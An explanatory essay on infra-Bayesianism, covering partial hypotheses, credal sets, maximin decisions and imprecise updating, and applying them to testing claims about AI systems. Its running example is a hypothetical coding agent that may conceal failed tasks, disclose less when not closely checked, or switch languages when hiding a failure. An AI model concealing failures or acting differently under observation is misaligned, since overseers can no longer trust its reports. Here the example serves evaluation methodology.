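# Infra-Bayesianism and partial hypotheses: reasoning about AI systems when no hypothesis is exactly true

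## What goes wrong when the true hypothesis is missing

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical framework for learning and decision-making in which a single hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it in 2020 for situations where none of the hypotheses being considered is exactly true, which ordinary Bayesian statistics handles badly. Such situations are common because people have to make predictions about things like the weather, or an AI system together with its users, without an exact model that a computer could run in reasonable time.

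Bayesian inference starts from a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every possible course of observations. Before seeing any data, the reasoner gives each hypothesis a weight, its prior probability. Once data arrive, the probability a hypothesis assigned to them is its likelihood. The reasoner multiplies each prior by the corresponding likelihood and rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads with probability 3/4, and the reasoner gives each possibility a prior of 1/2. The first flip comes up heads. The likelihoods are 1/2 and 3/4, the products are 1/4 and 3/8, and after rescaling, the posterior probability that the coin is biased is 3/5. For the next flip, the reasoner averages the two predictions using the new weights, which gives a probability of 0.65 for heads.

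Because the method updates probabilities by multiplying them, a hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays there. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, a reasoner with only these two hypotheses will never learn this, however long the pattern continues.

A learning problem is realizable if the true process is among the hypotheses considered, and non-realizable if it is not. A closely related condition is that the prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true hypothesis some positive weight w, however small. The reasoner's overall distribution P is the weighted average of all the hypotheses, including the true distribution Q, so P gives every event at least w times the probability Q gives it. If w is one in a thousand, P's probability for any sequence of observations is at least a thousandth of Q's, even if the sequence is a billion observations long.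 Each seriously wrong prediction lowers P's probability relative to Q's, so the reasoner cannot make many of them.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic theorem of this kind in 1962, and QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives a modern proof. They assumed that any event with P-probability zero also has Q-probability zero, which is a little weaker than assuming a grain of truth. Then, with Q-probability 1, the largest difference between the probabilities P and Q give to any event in the entire remaining future shrinks to zero as data accumulate. Brittany Gelb (2025) points out in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that when an agent also acts, its predictions converge only for the course of action it actually follows, and it may stay wrong indefinitely about what would have happened had it acted differently.

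### Three coins and one rule

To show what happens without such a condition, Gelb gives one Bayesian reasoner three sequences of coin flips. The reasoner assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with all biases equally likely beforehand. Under those assumptions, Bayesian updating reduces to Laplace's rule of succession: after h heads in N flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(N + 2).

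The first sequence comes from a real biased coin. By the law of large numbers, the share of heads approaches the true bias, and so does the formula's output. This case goes well even though a prior spread evenly over all biases gives any particular one, say 0.65, a probability of exactly zero. The problem is therefore realizable, but the prior has no grain of truth, and QuantEcon notes that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover a coin whose bias is fixed in this way. Other theorems cover this case. In QuantEcon's simulation of such a coin, one agent starts by giving heads a probability of 1/9 and another starts at 8/9. After 600 flips, both are close to 0.65, and their greatest disagreement about any future event has dropped from 0.99 to 0.23.

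In the second sequence, heads and tails strictly alternate. No biased coin behaves like that, so the true process is missing from the hypotheses. Laplace's rule converges to a probability of 1/2 for heads. For some purposes this is fine, such as correctly predicting fifty heads in the next hundred flips. But the reasoner never notices the pattern, and after every odd-numbered flip the rule very slightly favors the outcome that just occurred, when the other always comes next. This error shrinks as N grows. Gelb considers this a reasonable approximation, the best available within the hypothesis class.

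The third sequence consists of runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven flips the reasoner has seen five heads and two tails, so it gives heads a probability of 6/9, but the next eight flips are all tails. After 1,023 flips it has seen 341 heads and 682 tails, so it gives tails a probability of almost exactly 2/3, but the next 1,024 flips are all heads. At the end of every run, the rule favors the side that is about to stop coming up. It also recovers slowly. In the run of 1,024 heads, it takes 341 flips to raise the probability of heads to 1/2, and in the next run it takes 683 flips to raise the probability of tails to 1/2.

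More data make this reasoner more confident without making it any better. By flip 1,023 its posterior is so narrow that it is about 95 percent certain the coin's bias toward heads lies within three percentage points of one third. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) warns that Bayesian agents with a misspecified model can become "confidently wrong", as this one does. The problem is its starting assumption that the flips come from a coin with a fixed bias. The share of heads from such a coin must eventually settle down, so the prior gives that event a probability of 1. In the third sequence, however, the share of heads swings between one third and two thirds forever, and the closest coin depends on when one stops counting. Updating cannot correct the mistake, because no finite number of flips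 will lower a probability of 1.

### Why the truth is usually missing

A longer list of hypotheses doesn't fully solve these problems. Someone who suspects doubling runs can add them to the list, but a reasoner can't include everything, because the no-free-lunch theorems rule out learning from a class that treats every possible environment alike. There is also a more specific obstacle to including the actual world.

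A forecaster has to compute what each of its hypotheses predicts, compare the predictions with the data and combine them. Kosoy (2017) observes in *Forecasting using incomplete models* that this takes more computation than any one of the hypotheses does. Realizability therefore requires an environment simpler than the observer. The real world contains the observer and other things at least as complicated, so it is not among the observer's hypotheses. Gelb calls this limitation irreflexivity. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy described Bayesian agents as having a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity. All their hypotheses take little computation, so they assign that claim probability 1, much as the coin reasoner assigns probability 1 to the claim that frequencies settle.

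A second argument doesn't depend on counting computing steps. If an agent reads a perfect prediction of its next action, it can do the opposite. An agent with a perfect model of itself could do the opposite of whatever that model predicted, so it can't have such a model. The same problem arises when two agents model each other, because a perfect model of someone who perfectly models you would contain a perfect model of you.

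Game theorists know a version of this as the grain of truth problem. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) illustrates it with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class H. Each wants low regret, meaning a payoff not far below a stated benchmark, whichever strategy in H the other uses. But a strategy that does well against everything in H may not itself belong to H, and if Alice plays such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false.

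*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs a class of environments that does contain its own Bayesian agents, but the construction relies on a reflective oracle. This imaginary device answers questions about how programs will behave, including programs that consult the device, and it answers at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. The class consists of the environments that can be computed with the oracle's help. The paper describes the solution as "purely theoretical", although computable approximations exist. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can keep issuing guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though it can't determine when they have settled. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) considers whether this makes the approach plausible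 for human players. The obstacle it identifies is that all the players must use the same oracle, and it is hard to see why they would. Kosoy and Pathak still list the search for a general and natural class as an open problem.

Vinayak Pathak raised a good objection to the computational argument in the comments on Gelb's post. He asked when a learner needs to simulate the thing it is learning about. Suppose a process assigns a number to every graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines), and the learner has only two hypotheses. Under the first, the number is the size of the largest clique, a group of points all joined to each other. Under the second, it is the size of the largest independent set, a group with no two points joined. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for either quantity, so an efficient learner can't simulate either hypothesis. But if the learner can choose the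 graphs, it needs only one question to tell the hypotheses apart. It submits n points with every pair joined, for which the largest clique has size n and the largest independent set has size 1. Pathak concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the whole class of hypotheses and can't be determined by how hard each one is to evaluate.

The respondent in that thread agreed with the point but called it "mostly immaterial". Outside contrived examples, classes that are feasible to learn seldom contain hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. A designer would need a class that people can write down in practice, that a machine can learn from, and that includes an exact description of the universe. The respondent found it extremely implausible that any class meets all three conditions. Designers build learning algorithms because they don't know most of what the algorithm will have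 to find out, so the class has to be very broad and build in little prior knowledge. Pathak's two-member class works because somebody already knew nearly everything about the process.

This reply rests on a judgment of plausibility. It isn't a theorem. Still, the clique example has another limit that favors the computational argument. Once the learner has asked its question, it knows which function produces the labels, but given a new graph with a few thousand points it generally can't say what the label will be. Identification came cheap and prediction didn't, and a forecaster needs prediction. (Pathak went on to write the 2026 paper with Kosoy, which opens with the failure of realizability.)

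A false model can still be useful. The reasoner with the alternating coin had one and did tolerably well, but it had no guarantee of doing so, because nothing in the Bayesian calculation distinguishes harmless errors from the kind in the third sequence. Learning theorists' standard response is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the best member of some class. Kosoy and Pathak explain why this is often unavailable. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labeled examples, some natural problems are easy in the realizable case but computationally intractable in the agnostic one. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the results of its own actions, agnostic learning usually also requires an unmanageable amount of data. According to Kosoy, guarantees for agnostic forecasting usually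 cover only the near future.

Another option is to make a weaker assumption about the world. When Appel and Kosoy wrote *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* in 2020, the best result they could find for Bayesian inference with the true hypothesis missing was one by Shalizi. It assumes ergodicity, meaning roughly that the environment settles into a stable statistical pattern. The doubling runs never settle into one. Kosoy said on AXRP that physical systems reach such a state at thermodynamic equilibrium, and that everything interesting happens before then.

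### A set of distributions as one hypothesis

Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. A world too complex to describe in full can still have simple features that a learner may be able to pick up. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a stream of bits in which every other bit is 0. The remaining bits might follow a rule that no computer could work out. An ordinary hypothesis has to give probabilities for those bits too, and will probably get them wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be the set of all probability distributions under which every other bit is certain to be 0, whatever they imply about the rest. This set contains the true distribution however the remaining bits behave.

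Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Kosoy why a reasoner shouldn't be an ordinary Bayesian and put a prior over the collection. She answered that averaging many distributions produces one distribution, which makes definite predictions about every bit. For the reasoner to compute that average, the predictions must also have limited complexity, which brings back the dogma that the sets were meant to remove. In the coin example, if the open bits come in runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8, a reasoner that has averaged over them with Laplace's prior will be right about the zeros. But at the end of each run of open bits, it will be about two-thirds sure that the run will continue, which is wrong. A reasoner that keeps the full set avoids this error because it makes no forecast about the open bits.

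The formal object is a credal set, which is a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg discussed an urn of 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportion. An observer who has no grounds for preferring one proportion to another is in a state of Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, and assigns no probabilities to the proportions. A Bayesian who knows nothing about the urn might assign red a probability of 1/2 with little confidence, whereas an observer with Knightian uncertainty assigns no single probability and keeps every value from 0 to 1 in the credal set.

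Now suppose the observer learns that at most 25 of the 100 balls are red. The set shrinks to the distributions that give red a probability between 0 and 1/4. This set is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary values, 0 and 1/4. It is also convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of its members. An urn of 100 balls can't have a 10.5 percent chance of red, but if someone tossed a coin to choose between an urn with ten red balls and one with eleven, the chance of red would be 10.5 percent. An observer who can't exclude either urn has no basis for excluding the mixture. The distributions that give red a probability of either at most 1/4 or at least 3/4 do not form a credal set, because an even mixture of 1/4 and 3/4 gives 1/2, which is outside the set.

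The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For the urn with at most 25 red balls:

| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| The ball is red | 0 | 1/4 |
| The ball is black | 3/4 | 1 |

The upper probability of red is 1 minus the lower probability of black. The two lower probabilities add up to 3/4, and the remaining 1/4 measures how much the observer has left unspecified. With a single distribution, the lower and upper probabilities would be equal, as in ordinary probability.

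Payoffs work the same way. The lower expectation of a bet is its smallest expected payoff over all the distributions in the set. A ticket that pays $10 if the ball is red has a lower expectation of $0, because the urn may contain no red balls. A ticket that pays $10 if the ball is black has a lower expectation of $7.50, from the case of 25 red balls. Someone who holds both tickets collects $10 whatever happens, so the pair has a lower expectation of $10, although the separate lower expectations add up to only $7.50. In ordinary probability, the expected value of the pair would equal the sum of the two tickets' expected values. That fails here because no single urn is the worst case for both tickets. Infra-Bayesian agents choose the action with the highest lower expectation, which is called the maximin rule. Adding mixtures to make the set convex doesn't change any lower expectation, since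 a mixture of two distributions never has a lower expected payoff than the worse of the two.

A hypothesis in the form of a credal set is a partial hypothesis, which fixes some features of what will happen and leaves others open. It is true if its set contains the actual distribution at every step, and it does not constrain the probability of an event if the set allows every value from 0 to 1. Several partial hypotheses about a process can be true at once, but at most one ordinary hypothesis can be, because each ordinary hypothesis describes the process completely. If the urn holds 20 red balls, "at most 25 are red" and "at least 10 are red" are both true, and a reasoner gains by using both.

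So the realizability requirement is weaker, but the learner still needs at least one true hypothesis among those it considers, which is why Kosoy called the setting "partially realizable". A partial hypothesis can also be true but useless. For example, the set of all distributions is always true but gives no information about anything uncertain. The approach is useful to the extent that the world has features simple enough to state and compute, yet informative enough to act on.

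### Where the framework came from

Sets of probabilities are much older than infra-Bayesianism. The philosopher Isaac Levi used them to represent states of belief and called them credal sets; his main work on the subject appeared in 1980. The statistician Peter Walley published a general theory of such sets in 1991, and the field is called imprecise probability. Kosoy took credal sets from this field, though she said on AXRP that she had only vaguely heard of it when she came up with the idea. She considers the new contributions to be the link to reinforcement learning and a generalization of credal sets that she and Appel needed to update them consistently.

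The first step was Kosoy's 2017 paper on forecasting, which calls partial hypotheses "incomplete models". It makes forecasts using an imaginary betting market adapted from earlier work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Its main theorem, a counterpart to Blackwell and Dubins, is that the forecasts converge to every true incomplete model on a countable list. The paper deals only with prediction, so its forecaster watches a sequence and takes no actions.

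In 2020 Appel, who posts under the name Diffractor, tried to condense Kosoy's scattered posts on incomplete models into one short article. The mathematics didn't quite work, Kosoy found a more general structure that did, and five months later the two published a sequence of posts under the new name, infra-Bayesianism. According to the sequence, almost all the ideas and theorems were Kosoy's, while Appel did the writing and turned proof sketches into proofs. The sequence extended the approach from agents that only observe to agents that also act. The posts are hard to read, and they now open with a note advising newcomers to start with Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead, because the notation is obsolete and the presentation was never designed for teaching. Gelb's five-part series, from 2025, begins with the coin sequences and stays with credal sets until its last part.

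Kosoy used the term "incomplete model" in 2017. Gelb's series calls the equivalent for an agent that acts a "crisp causal law", and the 2026 paper with Pathak calls learning problems of this type "robust". Work on implementing the method is recent. Aryal and colleagues describe their May 2026 program, which handles small decision problems with a finite number of outcomes, as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner.

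## Writing a claim about an AI system as a set of probability distributions

To write a claim as a partial hypothesis, one lists the possible outcomes, expresses the claim as a condition on their probabilities, and includes every distribution that meets the condition. This includes distributions that the person making the claim doesn't expect. For example, if the claim is only that an AI system will reply in English, the set has to include distributions under which every reply is an insult, even if the person expects polite replies.

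One of the conditions in Kosoy's 2017 paper is that every second bit in a sequence repeats the one before it. The first two bits could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. The condition gives 01 and 10 a probability of zero and lets 00 and 11 have any probabilities that add up to 1, so the set includes distributions that make either one certain. Over the whole sequence, the set contains every distribution under which, with probability 1, the two bits in every pair match.

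In another example, the symbols are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the condition is that the next one is odd. The probabilities of 1 and 3 then add up to 1, but their split is unknown. Learning theorists already had a setting called "sleeping experts" for forecasters who predict at some times and abstain at others. Kosoy points out that a partial hypothesis can also apply at every step but concern only one property of the symbol.

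The third condition requires each of three symbols to have a probability of at least 0.1 at every step. Kosoy interprets this as a noisy sensor that outputs a random symbol 30 percent of the time and otherwise reports the true state of some process. The random outputs alone give each symbol a probability of 0.1, and the process can distribute the other 0.7 in any way, so the upper probability of each symbol is 0.8.

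When each step has only two possible outcomes, 0 and 1, a credal set for the next outcome is an interval of probabilities for 1. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses this to write a hypothesis about a whole sequence as a lower and an upper bound on the probability of 1 after every possible history, where a history is the string of outcomes so far. For the repeating bits, the bounds are 0 and 1 at the first bit of each pair, so the hypothesis doesn't constrain that bit. At the second bit, both bounds equal the first bit.

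Sets of this kind are always convex. Let P(h) be the probability of a history h, and P(h1) the probability that h occurs and a 1 follows. If the bounds after h are l and u, the condition is

l × P(h) ≤ P(h1) ≤ u × P(h).

If two distributions satisfy these inequalities, so does any weighted average of them, because averaging the inequalities preserves them. The bounds don't constrain what follows a history with probability zero, since all three terms are then zero.

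### Claims that depend on the input

Most claims about AI systems depend on the input, so a partial hypothesis can assign a separate credal set to each input. Gelb's series illustrates this with three people who each have zero, one or two cats. For William, the set contains only the distribution that makes two cats certain. For Carl, it contains every distribution that gives two cats a probability of zero, so he may have one cat or none. For Amalie, it contains all distributions, so the hypothesis doesn't constrain how many cats she has.

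*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) applies this idea to repeated interaction. In each round a learner takes an action and receives an observation, and the hypothesis assigns each action a credal set of distributions over observations. The hypothesis is true if, after every history and for every action, the actual distribution of the next observation lies in the set for that action. For a claim about an AI system, the tester is the learner, the actions are the tester's inputs, and the observations are the system's outputs. A round can also be a whole session, with the tester's plan for the session as the action and the full transcript as the observation.

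Under this definition, the system can use a different distribution from the set in each round, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far, including what the tester did. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but describing the people around it requires a set of distributions, because they may react to their earlier dealings with the robot in ways that are hard to predict. In the same way, a claim can be true of an AI system that adapts to its tester, as long as the system's probabilities stay inside the set.

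### Three claims about a coding agent

Consider a hypothetical coding agent. In each round, a tester gives it a programming task, a test suite checks the code, and the agent sees the result and writes a reply. After a failure, the reply either discloses the failure or doesn't, and it is either in English or in another language, which makes four possible outcomes. Here are three claims about this agent:

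- A: After a failed task, the agent discloses the failure with probability at least 0.9, whatever came before.
- B: After a failed task, the agent discloses the failure with probability at most 0.7, whatever came before.
- S: The agent's reply is in English with probability at least 0.95, whatever came before.

| Claim | Probability of disclosure after a failure | Probability of a reply in English |
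|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| B | 0 to 0.7 | 0 to 1 |
| S | 0 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 |

S does not constrain disclosure. A and B do not constrain the language of the reply or anything the agent does after its code passes.

The phrase "whatever came before" makes A much stronger than a claim about averages. Suppose the developer has two versions of the agent, one that always discloses failures and one that never does, and installs one at random, with a 90 percent chance of choosing the first. Before the choice, the probability that the agent will disclose any given failure is 0.9. But once it has concealed one failure, the probability that it will disclose the next is zero, so A is false. The probability that this agent conceals ten failures in a row is one in ten, whereas under A it would be at most 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion.

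A can be true of an agent that adapts to the tester. For example, the agent might disclose every failure while the tester is checking its work closely, and disclose with probability 0.9 when the tester stops. But A is false of an agent that discloses every failure except after a reprimand, when the probability drops to 0.6, even if reprimands are so rare that the agent discloses 99 percent of its failures overall.

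### Combining and weakening claims

Two claims asserted together are represented by the intersection of their sets, which contains only the distributions that both claims allow. If the intersection of two credal sets is not empty, it is also a credal set. Asserting A and S together means that the agent discloses a failure with probability at least 0.9 and replies in English with probability at least 0.95. This does not specify how the two behaviors are related. The agent might conceal 10 percent of its failures in English and disclose another 5 percent in French, so the lower probability of a disclosure in English is 0.85.

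Claims A and B can't both be true, because no probability is both at least 0.9 and at most 0.7. The intersection of their sets is therefore empty. Both claims are false for an agent that discloses with probability 0.8.

The contradiction depends on treating the failure as part of the input to the agent's reply. If the tester instead treats it as one of the outcomes, A becomes the condition that the probability of a disclosed failure is at least 0.9 times the probability of a failure, and B the condition that it is at most 0.7 times the probability of a failure. Both conditions hold if the agent never fails, because every term is then zero. The intersection is no longer empty, and consists of exactly the distributions under which the agent never fails. Someone who combined these conditions would conclude that the agent's code always works, though neither claim was about whether the code works.

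Weakening a claim enlarges its set. If the threshold in A drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the new set contains the old one, so the weaker claim is true whenever A is. The weakest claim is the set of all distributions, which is true of every system but uninformative.

Because of this nesting, Appel and Kosoy use a distance between hypotheses that depends on direction. To find the distance from one set to another, they measure how far each distribution in the first set is from the nearest one in the second, then take the largest of these distances. For the probability of disclosure, the distance from A to the weaker claim is zero, because the weaker claim allows every probability that A allows. The distance from the weaker claim to A is 0.1, because the weaker claim allows a probability of 0.8 and the nearest value that A allows is 0.9. A learner can therefore gather evidence against A by observing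 an agent that satisfies only the weaker claim, but it will never find a reason to reject the weaker claim by observing an agent that satisfies A.

### What one convex set cannot express

Combining claims with "or" is harder than combining them with "and". Suppose a developer has released two versions of the agent, one that satisfies A and one that satisfies B, and the tester doesn't know which one is running. The probability of disclosure is then either at most 0.7 or at least 0.9. These values don't form a convex set, and adding mixtures to make it convex fills the gap between them. For a single reply, the resulting credal set allows every probability from 0 to 1, including values such as 0.8 that the original claim excluded.

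The same thing happens to the claim that the agent either always discloses its failures or never does. For a single reply, the claim allows disclosure probabilities of 0 and 1, and mixing these gives every probability in between. The set preserves more of the claim if the outcomes are whole sequences of replies, because the tester can then require all the replies to agree. This excludes an agent that discloses every other failure, but not one that has a 50 percent chance of disclosing the first failure and then repeats that choice every time.

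*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 1992) raises this difficulty with a die. Its maker has biased it so that either 1 comes up with probability 1/12 and 2 with probability 3/12, or the other way round. The convex set containing both distributions also contains that of a fair die, although the observer knows that the die isn't fair. Kyburg and Pittarelli accept that intermediate odds may be reasonable for a single bet, but argue that such odds are bound to lose money over a long series of throws.

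Requiring a set of distributions to be convex can also prevent it from expressing the claim that two behaviors are independent. Suppose one agent always discloses its failures and always replies in English, and a second agent never does either. For each agent, the two behaviors are probabilistically independent, because learning about one tells an observer nothing new about the other. In an even mixture of the two agents, however, a reply that discloses a failure is certain to be in English, although only half of all replies are. A convex set that includes both agents has to include this mixture, in which the behaviors are dependent. Kyburg and Pittarelli consider this the most serious problem, because people often have good causal grounds for judging things independent, and because independence makes calculations much easier.

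A person may also believe that the agent discloses failures at a fixed but unknown rate. A hypothesis that allows any probability from 0.1 to 0.5 in each round doesn't capture this, since the agent could use 0.1 in one round and 0.5 in the next. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a survey of planning with uncertain probabilities, discusses the distinction between fixed and changing probabilities. Researchers in that field imagine an adversary, "nature", that picks the worst probabilities the set allows. Nature chooses only once under static uncertainty, but can choose again at every step under dynamic uncertainty.

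For some planning problems, the distinction doesn't change the worst-case payoff, but it affects learning, because past results are evidence about a fixed rate. Aryal and colleagues simulated a choice between two slot machines whose chances of paying out could change at every step. The first machine's chance stayed between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. Their infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, even if the first has paid out more often so far, because nothing in the hypothesis connects past chances to future ones.

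A set of distributions over whole sequences can exclude an agent that switches from 0.1 to 0.5 partway through, if the set consists of every fixed-rate process and all their mixtures. The mixtures add distributions in which outcomes are not independent, as Kyburg and Pittarelli show with a coin that has a fixed chance of heads somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. An even mixture of the two extremes gives heads a probability of 0.3 on each toss, but it gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.13, whereas independent tosses would give 0.09.

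Someone who used this mixture to set prices would pay $13 for a ticket that returns $100 on two heads. The same person would sell, for $25.50, a ticket that returns $150 on heads followed by tails. If the coin's true chance of heads is p, an opponent who takes the other side of both bets has an expected gain, in dollars, of

150p − 250p² − 12.5.

The gain is zero if p is 0.1 or 0.5 and positive in between, with a maximum of $10 at 0.3. So the opponent can expect to profit from almost any coin that fits the bettor's beliefs.

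This argument works against someone who picks one distribution from the convex set and bets accordingly, as Levi's theory permits, but not against the maximin rule. An infra-Bayesian agent would turn down the pair of bets because their lower expectation is a loss of $10, with or without the mixtures. The single set has a different shortcoming for this agent, because it contains no information about how plausible each rate was to begin with.

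Giving each input its own set creates another limit, unrelated to convexity. Suppose someone claims that the agent discloses failures equally often whether or not the prompt mentions a test. A hypothesis that requires a disclosure probability of at least 0.9 for both kinds of prompt still allows a probability of 1 when the prompt mentions a test and 0.9 when it doesn't. To exclude this, the hypothesis has to link the probabilities for the two kinds of prompt.

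Ignoring such links makes the worst case look worse than it is. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, one unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9 governs the results of two different actions. If this probability is fixed before the agent acts, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of 75. If it can instead depend on which action the agent takes, the guaranteed expected reward falls to 55. However, keeping the links makes the problems harder to solve, as *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) explains.

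### Using several sets

The usual way around the limits of convexity is to keep several credal sets as separate hypotheses and give each a prior probability. "Always discloses" and "never discloses" can then each have probability 1/2. For a fixed but unknown rate, one can divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals and write a hypothesis for each. Under each hypothesis, the rate can still vary within the interval but can't leave it. Evidence can shift probability between the hypotheses.

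In Aryal and colleagues' program, sets can be combined with or without weights. A weighted mixture contains every weighted average of one distribution from each set. An unweighted combination pools the sets, and the worst case is taken over all their distributions. Suppose A has a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2. The lower probability that the agent discloses its first failure is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72, and the upper probability is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. Without weights, the lower probability is 0 and the upper probability is 1.

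The weights make the forecast much more informative, but someone has to supply them. A tester who has no grounds for choosing 0.8 over 0.5 still faces the problem that credal sets were meant to address. The number of hypotheses also grows quickly. One could approximate independence between two behaviors by writing a hypothesis for each combination of narrow ranges. With ten ranges per behavior, two behaviors take 100 hypotheses and six take a million. Aryal and colleagues list small hypothesis spaces among the limitations of their program.

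Dropping the convexity requirement, as Kyburg and Pittarelli preferred, seems to make decisions that unfold over many steps harder to compute, although they suggested it might not. Suilen and colleagues consider calculating the worst-case value of a given plan when the probabilities are fixed but unknown. They report that this takes polynomial time if the set is convex and has no links between situations or actions. If the set isn't convex, the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method is known. Even a short list of fully specified environments, one of which is the real one, is a nonconvex set. Dropping convexity wouldn't help with forecasting either, at least under Kosoy's 2017 theorem. She notes that its guarantee for a nonconvex set is the same as for the convex set obtained by adding all the mixtures.

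### From a measured frequency to an interval

The numbers in a claim often come from tests. Suppose the coding agent fails 20 tasks and discloses 18 of the failures. The most common way to calculate a margin of error is based on the central limit theorem. If a share q of N trials came out positive, the 95 percent interval is q plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of q(1 − q)/N. Here it runs from 0.77 to 1.03, even though a probability can't exceed 1. If the agent had disclosed all 20 failures, the interval would have no width, which would wrongly imply certainty that the agent always discloses.

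Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in the results of a real 20-question test of language models. In their simulations with 100 questions and a known true rate, intervals that should have contained that rate 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for yes/no data, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) supports using the Wilson interval. On yes/no data with only 15 items, Wilson intervals contained the true value 96 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the basic bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the data.

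The Wilson interval for 18 disclosures out of 20 failures runs from 0.70 to 0.97. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 0.84 to 1, which still isn't enough to establish A. If the agent discloses every failure, the lower end first reaches 0.9 at 35 out of 35.

The tester can use such an interval as a credal set, but the resulting hypothesis may be false, because a 95 percent interval misses the true rate about one time in 20. A hypothesis with a separate interval for each input is true only if every interval contains its true rate, so the risk grows with the number of inputs. With ten inputs and independent errors, the chance of at least one miss is about 40 percent. Using 99.5 percent intervals reduces that chance to below 5 percent but makes the sets wider.

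More data make these intervals narrower, which can lead to a mistake. If the agent disclosed 9,000 of 10,000 failures, the Wilson interval would run from 0.894 to 0.906. As a partial hypothesis about every round, this would mean that the probability of disclosure stays in that range after every possible history. The data don't support that, because they are equally compatible with an agent that discloses every failure in Python, which accounts for 80 percent of its failures, and only half of its failures in other languages. Collecting more results reduces the sampling error but not the real variation in the agent's behavior, so the set has to be wide enough to cover that variation.

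The formulas assume that all the trials are independent and have the same rate. Bowyer and colleagues warn that results from different kinds of task don't meet this condition, and recommend analyzing each kind separately. Questions that share a source, such as several about the same passage of text, aren't independent either, because if the passage is hard for a model, it will tend to get all of them wrong. Twenty failures from four software projects may therefore contain much less information than twenty from twenty different projects. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small tests with grouped questions, even the standard correction for grouping didn't make the usual intervals reliable.

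A tester who wants evidence for A could estimate an interval for the rate separately for each programming language, for long and short sessions, and for rounds that follow a reprimand. The set could then run from the lowest endpoint of these intervals to the highest. This still covers only the kinds of history that came up in testing. If no one has ever reprimanded the agent, the tester has no frequency for rounds that follow a reprimand, and has to either defend a bound of 0.9 there on other grounds or change the hypothesis so that it doesn't constrain those rounds.

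## Updating a set of distributions on what is observed

A tester who has written claims as credal sets has to revise them as the agent's replies come in. The obvious method is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. After an observation L, a distribution P gives an event X the updated probability P(X and L) / P(L). Distributions that gave L a probability of zero drop out, and the smallest and largest of the remaining ratios are the new lower and upper probabilities of X. Statisticians call this the generalized Bayes rule.

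In *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Pires (2002) argues that the method suits people who judge their options by the worst case. It keeps distributions under which the observation was very unlikely, which can seem extreme, but Pires thinks a cautious person wouldn't reject a distribution without being sure it was false.

The method can make a forecast vaguer no matter what is observed. It can also lead an agent to abandon a good plan partway through.

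### Observations that make a forecast vaguer

Suppose the tester asserts claims A and S together, which require disclosure with probability at least 0.9 and a reply in English with probability at least 0.95. The agent fails a task, and the tester learns which language the reply is in before reading it. If the reply is in English, the lower probability of disclosure falls from 0.9 to about 0.895 (0.85/0.95), because disclosures in English may make up only 85 percent of all replies when 95 percent are in English. If the reply isn't in English, the lower probability falls to 0, because the set includes an agent that switches to French only when it conceals something. The upper probability stays at 1 in both cases. Learning the language therefore widens the interval for disclosure whichever language it is, which is called dilation.

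Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, discuss a more extreme case. Someone tosses a fair coin, and a boxer fights a wrestler. A witness tells an observer only whether the two results "agree", meaning either heads and a win for the boxer or tails and a win for the wrestler. For simplicity, assume that the coin and the fight are independent, and let p be the boxer's chance of winning. The probability of heads becomes p if the witness reports agreement and 1 − p otherwise. If the observer has no idea who will win, p could be anything from 0 to 1, so the observer's probability for heads widens from exactly 1/2 to that whole range, whatever the witness reports. The effect is milder if the observer knows something about the fighters. For example, if p is between 0.4 and 0.8, the interval for heads becomes 0.4 to 0.8 after agreement and 0.2 to 0.6 after disagreement.

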